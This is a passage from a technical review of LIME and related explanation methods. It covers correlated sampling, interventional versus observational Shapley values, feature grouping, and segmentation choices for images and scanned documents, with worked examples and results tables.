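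Shi, Du and Fan (2020), in *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity*, applied the idea to text by keeping or removing grammatically related words together. On 1,000 Chinese reviews, their method had a higher R² than LIME in 98.4% of cases. They also replaced the linear surrogate with a more flexible nonlinear one, which could have raised R² even without the change in sampling.

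### Inpainting hidden regions

Inpainting fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, used it to replace the flat patches of colour that LIME puts over hidden regions. They first tried eight simple fills, including black and various average colours, on a photograph of a sticking plaster. LIME did not rank the region containing the plaster first with any of these fills.

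LILI fills the hidden regions with a neural network called LaMa. It was compared with LIME-G, an earlier method that uses an older network, DeepFill. Both methods still choose which regions to hide by independent coin flips, so inpainting changes only what appears in those regions.

LILI also enlarges each hole by a few pixels, because the regions often miss the edge of an object and LaMa can rebuild the whole object from the sliver that remains. In one photograph, LaMa redrew three rose hips that were supposed to be removed. With holes enlarged by eight pixels, it filled the space with background instead.

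Lindl and colleagues evaluated the methods on ImageNet photographs classified by the InceptionV3 network:

| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from real images (FID) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score, lower is better | −1.63 | −1.64 to −1.74 | −1.69 to −1.82 |
| Agreement across runs (Kendall's W) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 9 | 12 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features that a neural network detects in two sets of images. In a comparison of 10,000 real photographs with five altered versions of each, LILI's samples were much more realistic by this measure than LIME's, but LIME-G's were less realistic than LIME's plain patches.

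For the saliency score, they cropped each of 100 photographs to a rectangle around the most important regions and tested whether the network still recognised it. Small crops that the network classifies confidently score best. The ranges in the table cover holes enlarged by 0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels. LILI's best average, at three pixels, beats LIME's by 0.19, equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller with the same predicted probability. This gain is modest, and the scores varied much more between photographs, with the middle half of LILI's scores at that setting spanning 1.07.

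To measure agreement, they explained each of 100 photographs ten times, keeping the regions fixed and enlarging the holes by five pixels for both inpainting methods. They then computed Kendall's W for the ten regions with the largest average weights. W is 0 when the rankings show no overall agreement and 1 when they are identical. For ten runs, the average rank correlation between two runs is (10W − 1)/9. This average is 0.88 for LIME, 0.84 for LILI and 0.69 for LIME-G.

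Filling hidden regions more realistically did not make the explanations more repeatable. Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, LIME always fills a given region with the same colour, but an inpainting network fills it differently depending on which other regions are hidden. A linear surrogate can't represent these differences, so they add noise. Second, the enlarged holes overlap neighbouring regions, so hiding one region changes part of another.

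LILI's lower agreement may be acceptable if it finds objects that LIME misses, as it did with the plaster. But LIME could draw about 2.7 times as many samples in the time LILI takes, which would make LIME even more stable.

### ALIME changes the distance

In ALIME, Shankaranarayana and Runje draw a large set of points once from a normal distribution, with each feature independent of the others. An autoencoder trained on real data converts the points and the instance into short codes, and ALIME uses the distance between codes to select and weight the points. Surveys often group ALIME with the methods above because it uses this autoencoder, although the autoencoder doesn't generate the samples. In *GLIME*'s terms, ALIME and DLIME differ in both their sampling distributions and their weights.

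The sample therefore still contains off-data inputs, and the new distance may not give them low weights. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.95 and a simple autoencoder compresses them to a single number. The best linear code is proportional to their sum. The point (−1.5, 1.5) is very unlikely in the real data, but it has the same code as an instance at (0, 0), so it gets the maximum weight when LIME explains that instance. An autoencoder with a longer code could keep the two points apart.

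Shankaranarayana and Runje tested ALIME with a small neural network on the same three medical datasets as DLIME, which have 11 to 20 features each. ALIME had a higher R² than LIME, and its coefficients varied less across ten runs on one instance from each dataset. These results support the new weighting, but they don't show that ALIME avoids unrealistic inputs.

### What correlated samples cost

Suppose the samples have equal weights and contain two standardised features with correlation ρ. If s is again the standard deviation of what the surrogate can't fit, the variance of each least-squares coefficient is the matching diagonal entry of

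(s²/n) · C⁻¹, where C has 1 on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere.

Inverting C gives

Var(β₁) = s² / (n(1 − ρ²)).

The first feature accounts for a share ρ² of the second one's variance, so only the remaining 1 − ρ² helps separate their effects. At a correlation of 0.95, that remainder is 0.0975, which is why the variance of the estimated coefficients is about ten times what it would be with independent features.

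| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by | Samples needed to match 5,000 independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 6,700 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 13,900 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 26,300 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 51,300 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 | 251,000 |

With more than two features, the share of a feature's variance that the others together explain replaces ρ². If ten features all have pairwise correlations of 0.95, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 18 times as large as it would be if the features were uncorrelated.

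When one coefficient is too high, the other is usually too low, so their errors tend to cancel when the two are added. The variance of the sum is 2s²/(n(1 + ρ)), which at a correlation of 0.95 is about half of what it would be with independent features. Correlated samples therefore give a good estimate of the combined effect of two related features, but a poor estimate of how much each contributes. This may help explain why CALIME's top-five lists were so unstable even though its surrogates fitted well.

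Realistic samples can outweigh this drawback if they make s much smaller. In the earlier two-feature example, where the model rises steeply outside the data, sampling with the true correlation gives β₁ a standard error of about 0.006, compared with 0.08 for independent sampling. The surrogate fits the realistic samples almost perfectly because they rarely reach the steep part.

Correlated samples can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Let f = x₁, and suppose the explanation may include only x₂. The least-squares coefficient is

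cov(x₂, x₁) / var(x₂) = 0.95,

and R² is 0.90. With independent samples, it would be 0. If the surrogate includes both features, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, so in this case the problem comes from leaving x₁ out.

A short explanation may leave out the right features even with unlimited samples. Suppose the model is f = x₁ + x₃, where x₁ and x₃ are independent, and an unused feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.7 with each. The output then has a correlation of 0.71 with both x₁ and x₃, but 0.99 with x₂, so a method that can report only one feature would choose x₂.

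### True to the model or true to the data

Whether giving credit to x₂ is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. The debate has mostly been about Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. A Shapley value measures how much the expected prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Calculating it requires choosing how to fill in the features that are still unknown.

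*Interventional* Shapley values fill them in without regard to the known features, much as LIME does. *Observational* or *conditional* values fill them in with what is likely given the known features. For f = x₁, a correlation of 0.95 and the instance (1, 1), the interventional values are 1 and 0. The observational values are

φ₁ = ½[1 + (1 − 0.95)] = 0.525

φ₂ = ½[0.95 + 0] = 0.475.

The two terms in each bracket are the changes in the expected prediction when the feature becomes known first and when it becomes known second. The unused feature gets almost half the credit because knowing it first reveals most of what x₁ would.

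*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether to use observational or interventional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that using observational values confuses association with causation, and recommended interventional values for almost every use. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred observational values for risk management, because computing interventional values involves testing the model on inputs that never occur and can give closely related features implausibly large effects.

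The argument for explaining the model is that an explanation should describe the system that made the decision. If a bank's model ignores x₂, changing x₂ won't help an applicant, and an auditor who reads that x₂ mattered will look for a fault that isn't there. An observational explanation can also change with the population, even if the model stays the same.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with a logistic regression trained on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the observational one. This follows largely from the definition of the interventional value. In a linear model, the interventional value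 of feature j is β_j(x_j − μ_j), where μ_j is the feature's average. That is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to its average.

The case for respecting dependence between features is strongest when the model has interactions, because an interventional explanation can then depend on arbitrary model outputs for feature combinations that never occur. Describing those outputs faithfully does not help someone who wants to understand a decision about a real person.

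Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. But they define the correct explanation as one based on conditional expectations, so someone who only wants to know what the linear model computes would not call the interventional values wrong.

The data can also matter more than the model when the purpose is discovery. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, plus noise. They trained a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by observational Shapley values found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, so a biologist deciding which genes to test next would prefer the observational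 ranking.

However, switching to an elastic net can have a similar effect. It adds a ridge penalty to the lasso and spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so even interventional values divide the credit among them.

Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features of 25,535 people. The model didn't use body mass index, but the observational explanation gave it some credit, and adding it to the features being explained reduced the credit given to the others. Giving credit to unused features could help reveal a model that discriminates through proxies, such as a lender's model that omits sex but uses features related to it, though Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

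They conclude that neither approach is always right, though they think most users of explanation methods want to understand the model. This seems reasonable for LIME, which is meant to explain a model's prediction. But a loan applicant needs an accurate explanation of how the model responds to changes that could actually happen, and neither independent sampling over the whole range nor purely observational sampling provides one.

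### Learning the dependence with many features

Independent sampling requires only the distribution of each feature, but dependence-aware sampling also requires the relations between features, which are hard to estimate when there are many. A covariance matrix for 100 features has 5,050 separate entries, and it describes only linear relations. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional distribution their approach needs is seldom known.

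With limited data, a generator can learn relations that do not exist. With n rows of d independent features, regressing one feature on the others gives an average R² of (d − 1)/(n − 1) by chance. For 100 features and 110 rows, this is 0.91. A generator that copied the sample's covariances would produce samples in which each feature is almost determined by the rest, and the variance of the surrogate's coefficients would be about 11 times as large as with independent sampling. With 10,000 rows, the average R² would be 0.01.

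Learning a causal graph requires at least as much information, because the graph also specifies the direction of each relation. For the breast-cancer data, Cinquini and Guidotti had 141 rows to learn the relations among 30 features (435 pairs).

Distance concentration also affects methods that rely on nearby training rows. With 1,000 rows of 100 independent, standardised features, the nearest row to a typical instance is about 11 away and the average row is about 14 away. A radius just large enough to include one row is therefore nearly large enough to include half the dataset. Botari and colleagues say their density sampler can be ineffective when there are many features.

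Compressing the data first reduces the number of relations between features to learn. But if MeLIME keeps 10 principal components of a table with 100 features, all its samples lie in a 10-dimensional subspace. Many sets of coefficients for the 100 features then fit those samples equally well, so the penalty or the feature selection determines which set the user sees.

The published tests on tabular data give little evidence of how these methods would perform at that size. The largest dataset had 20 features for the original DLIME and for ALIME, 4 for MeLIME and 30 for CALIME. Khadka and colleagues tested CALIME on a larger dataset, with 54 features, where its R² was higher than LIME's for all three networks but its explanations were less stable.

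## Explaining fewer, larger features

Learning how features depend on each other takes more data as their number grows. Another repair is to reduce the number of features, d. The modeller can drop columns before training, LIME can drop them when it fits the surrogate, or LIME can change related columns together as a group. These three operations solve different problems:

| | Selection before training | Selection inside LIME | Changing whole groups |
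|---|---|---|---|
| Features that count towards the distance | Only those kept | All | One per group |
| Impossible combinations of values | Fewer | As many as before | None within a group, still some between groups |
| Unused features that can outrank real ones | Fewer | As many as before | Fewer |
| Model explained | A new one | The original | The original |
| Detail in the explanation | Single columns | Single columns | Groups only |

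### Dropping columns

Visani and colleagues hold practitioners responsible for keeping the number of variables low enough for LIME, which usually means selecting features before training. Cutting a table from 200 columns to 20 reduces the number of column pairs from 19,900 to 190, so the sampler can break fewer relationships between features. The ranking also becomes more reliable. A feature with an effect of three standard errors ranks above all 19 unused features in about 78% of runs, but above all 199 in only about 51%.

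Using fewer columns does not make the explanation local, however. Even with 20 features, the default kernel gives near and far samples almost the same weight. A kernel width of 1 is usable with 20 features, unlike with 200, but the weighted samples still differ from the instance in most of their features.

Selecting columns before training also changes the model. That is fine for a bank building a new model, but an auditor who must explain a decision the bank has already made can't retrain the model that made it. When two columns are closely related, chance may determine which one is kept. *GRASP* (2026), a selection method for patient data, scores each group of columns by the average SHAP importance of its members and penalises weak groups more heavily, so correlated columns tend to be kept or dropped together.

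LIME selects features only after it has computed the kernel's distances over all the columns and run the model on samples in which any of the 200 columns may have changed. Selection therefore changes neither the distances nor the samples, and the effects of the dropped columns become noise in the fit. If 200 independent columns matter equally in an additive model, a surrogate that keeps ten of them can reproduce at most 5% of the variation in the output.

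### A table with 200 columns in 20 groups

Suppose a loan table has 20 groups of ten closely related columns, such as ten measures of card debt. A grouped version of LIME could work like this:

1. For each group, keep the applicant's ten values with probability 0.9.
2. For every other group, pick a training row at random and copy its ten values together.
3. Query the model on the result.
4. Fit a linear surrogate to 20 yes/no features, each equal to 1 if the group kept the applicant's values.

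Each sample changes two groups on average, or 20 columns. All samples can have equal weight because the sampler already keeps them close to the applicant, as in *GLIME*. Changing each column separately with the same probability would also change 20 columns on average, but about 13 of the 20 groups would then contain a mix of the applicant's values and other people's.

Only 900 of the 19,900 pairs of columns lie within a group, so grouping preserves less than 5% of the relations. These should be the strongest relations if the groups are well chosen. Relations between groups still break, so a sample can combine a 24-year-old's personal details with a 60-year-old's job history. Copying all the replaced groups from the same row would keep them consistent with each other, though not necessarily with the applicant's remaining values. KernelSHAP also takes a sample's replacement values from a single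 background row, as Patel describes, but it replaces individual columns rather than groups.

The earlier model f(x) = x₁ + 10 · max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 1) shows why the columns must change together. Its two features have a correlation of 0.95, and the second term is almost always zero in real data. At the instance (1, 1) the output is 1, while the average over real rows is about 0. If the sampler keeps each value with probability 0.9 and replaces the two separately, the results are:

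| Method | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| x₁ on its own | −2.78 |
| x₂ on its own | +0.12 |
| The two added afterwards | −2.66 |
| Both changed together | +1.00 |

Adding up the separate coefficients does not fix the explanation, because they already depend on the model's predictions for pairs of values that real data almost never contain. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) compare the same two procedures for Shapley values based on conditional expectations, and prove that they agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each group. The two-feature model meets both conditions when x₁ and x₂ form one group, yet with LIME the two procedures give results with opposite signs. The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME replaces the values in the group separately, without accounting for their dependence.

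**What a group's coefficient means.** For a linear model with coefficients λ_j, the coefficient of group G approaches

β_G = Σ_{j in G} λ_j (ξ_j − μ_j),

where μ_j is the average of column j in the training data. Many small effects in the same direction add up. If the surrogate typically misses by 0.2, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.009 with 5,000 samples. Ten columns that each contribute 0.01 would be hard to detect separately, but together they contribute 0.10, more than ten standard errors.

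Opposite effects within a group cancel. If one debt measure adds 0.10 to the score and another subtracts 0.10, their group gets a coefficient of zero. The surrogate also can't show which column in a group matters. Garreau and von Luxburg's result that features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero carries over to whole groups, if the sampler replaces each group independently of the others. But an unused column shares its group's coefficient if the model uses other columns in that group.

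How much this loss matters depends on how useful the ranking within a group was. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied SHAP feature rankings across models retrained with different random seeds. They prove that no ranking of collinear features can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. Two interchangeable features are equally likely to be ranked in either order. In their example of a credit model, income and the debt-to-income ratio each rank first in about half of 20 retrained versions. They propose averaging SHAP values over many models and reporting such features as tied, which also gives up the order within a group.

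This is a good reason not to treat the order as a fact about the data, but it is a weaker argument for grouping features in LIME, because LIME explains one fixed model. If that model uses sex and ignores a correlated column, an auditor needs to know which of the two it uses.

Some columns obviously belong together as one feature. A category such as occupation often enters a model as one-hot columns, one yes/no column per occupation. In Patel's study of the Adult dataset, 12 features became 106 columns this way. If LIME had perturbed those columns separately, it would have produced people with two occupations or none. With 15 equally common occupations, only about 38% of samples would have exactly one. Patel instead told LIME which features were categories, so it drew one occupation for each sample, though still independently of age and education.

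When the groups are less obvious, Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping columns by meaning or by statistical dependence. The number of terms in an exact Shapley value doubles with each feature, so going from 50 features to five groups cuts the computation by a factor of more than 10¹³. LIME saves much less because its computation does not double with each feature. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) also recommends group scores as the main explanation when features are strongly correlated, and reports that both SHAP and its own method ranked blocks of related features correctly after averaging within each block. These results support explaining groups in general, but they do not measure how much LIME improves when it perturbs whole groups.

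### Segmentation chooses the features of an image

Image LIME has always grouped pixels into regions and hidden whole regions, so the segmentation algorithm determines how many features there are and what each one can mean. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, has a tutorial called *Image and Text Classification LIME* in which pixels with the same group number form one feature. The group numbers come from ready-made object masks, which reduce a photograph to four features.

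Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested how much the choice of segments matters. They explained three networks' predictions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using either a 7 × 7 grid or SLIC, an algorithm that clusters pixels by colour and position, set to 49 clusters. To score the explanations, they hid each picture step by step, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and took the difference in the network's average confidence. With the same smoothing, LIME scored 15.0% on the grid and 17.4% with SLIC. Replacing LIME's regression with one of three other ways of scoring the SLIC regions changed the result by at most 0.6 percentage points.

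The number of samples mattered even more. With random sampling, LIME's average score was 6.8% with 50 samples, 24.1% with 400 and 25.8% with several thousand. A surrogate for 49 regions has 50 coefficients including the intercept, so 50 samples are barely enough to determine them. Fewer regions would require fewer samples. These tests used plain least squares without kernel weights, so they show the effect of segmentation separately from that of the kernel.

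### Scanned documents

SLIC does not outperform a grid on every kind of image. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* compared segmentations on scanned invoices, budgets and forms from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 pages, using a ResNet-50 trained to classify documents by type. Two of the methods, Quickshift and SLIC, group pixels by colour and position. The others used boxes around printed text detected by optical character recognition (OCR), a regular grid, or text boxes with a grid over the rest of the page.

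Consistency is the average rank correlation between the region scores of repeated runs. Insertion measures the network's confidence as regions reappear on a blacked-out page, most important first, so higher is better. Deletion measures its confidence as regions are removed in the same order, so lower is better.

| Segmentation | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
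| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
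| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The 4 × 4 grid gave the most consistent explanations, even though it cuts through words and tables. Consistency fell steadily as the grid around the text boxes became finer. Both results suggest that the number of regions matters at least as much as whether they follow the layout. The study did not compare segmentations with equal numbers of regions, so its results can't fully separate the two effects.

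Consistency and fidelity did not always improve together. Text boxes alone did well on every measure, but the 4 × 4 grid had a worse deletion score than SLIC despite being far more consistent. Treating the rest of the page as one region gave the highest R² and the worst deletion score, probably because that region is so large that blacking it out dominates the fit without helping to locate the evidence. The slight rise in R² for the finest grids may not be real, since fitting 300 regions to 1,000 samples of pure noise would produce an R² of about 0.3.

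The kernel may also have contributed. The study used Euclidean distance, a width of 1 and no ridge penalty, which are not the library's defaults. The kernel printed in the study uses the unsquared distance, which would give an effective sample size of about 88% of the samples for any number of regions. If the code squares the distance, as LIME normally does, the effective sample size would be about 5% with 16 regions and practically zero with 100. Coarse segmentations would then have a large advantage unrelated to layout.

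The choice of regions also affected what the explanations revealed. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes that indicate the document type, and networks learn to rely on them. In a sample of 60 pages, the text-box explanation ranked the code first on 15. SLIC explanations ranked the code among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. The comparison favours text boxes because it uses only pages where they succeeded. Still, a reader of the SLIC explanations would have missed the network's reliance on the code on most of these pages.

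### Regions that follow objects

For ordinary photographs, a segmentation network can outline whole objects. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduced DSEG-LIME, which uses a network called Segment Anything. DSEG-LIME discards regions smaller than 500 pixels, keeps the largest of any nested regions, and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest region. The user can then split the most important objects into parts and run LIME again.

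They tuned the conventional algorithms to produce similar numbers of regions, about 21 per picture, so this is a better test of the boundaries. The table gives results for standard LIME on 100 pictures with 256 samples each. The last two rows show the average standard deviation of the coefficients over 16 runs, so lower is better.

| | DSEG | SLIC | Three other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion check passed, EfficientNetB4 | 72 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 33 to 44 of 100 |
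| Variation between runs, EfficientNetB4 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 to 0.012 |
| Variation between runs, ResNet-101 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.018 to 0.019 |

The deletion check removes the highlighted regions and tests whether the prediction changes. DSEG did much better on this check than the other algorithms, although its highlighted regions were somewhat larger. Its stability was about the same as theirs, and slightly worse on ResNet-101. Together with the document study, this suggests that using fewer regions makes explanations more stable, while better boundaries mainly affect which parts of the image they can highlight.

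The advantage was not uniform. When Knab and colleagues removed regions one by one in order of importance, standard LIME did worse with DSEG than with SLIC (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better), though three LIME variants did better with DSEG. DSEG also took longer, at 28.5 seconds per explanation compared with 16.1 for SLIC. In a picture of a hermit crab on sand, it returned the whole image as a single region, so LIME had no separate regions to compare.

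In a survey of 87 people, DSEG's explanations scored an average of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the best alternative. People may prefer outlines of whole objects even when the network relies on something smaller, such as the texture of an animal's coat.

### The grouping is another setting

Two reasonable ways of grouping features can give very different explanations of the same prediction. Suppose a linear loan model gives an applicant these contributions relative to the average: income +0.08, savings +0.05, mortgage −0.07 and card debt −0.04. Grouping by meaning puts income with savings (+0.13 in total) and mortgage with card debt (−0.11). Grouping by correlation might pair income with mortgage (+0.01), since people who earn more tend to borrow more for a house, and savings with card debt (+0.01).

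| Grouping | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| By meaning | Income and savings: +0.13 | Mortgage and card debt: −0.11 |
| By correlation | Income and mortgage: +0.01 | Savings and card debt: +0.01 |

Both explanations are correct and add up to +0.02, but one shows two strong effects in opposite directions and the other shows almost nothing. More samples would not reduce this difference. Grouping correlated features best keeps the sampler from generating impossible combinations, but those groups may be the least useful to the applicant.

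Larger groups can also rank higher just because they contain more columns, so 30 weak columns together can outrank a single strong one. *GRASP* and *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* average within groups, which removes this advantage but dilutes the effect of a strong column grouped with weak ones.

Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for grouping features and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. In LIME, each grouping needs new model queries, because the samples change different columns together. A check that needs fewer queries is to split only the highest-ranked group into smaller ones and explain the prediction again, as DSEG-LIME does with objects. This can miss a group whose members' effects cancel out, like income and mortgage here, because such a group never ranks highest.
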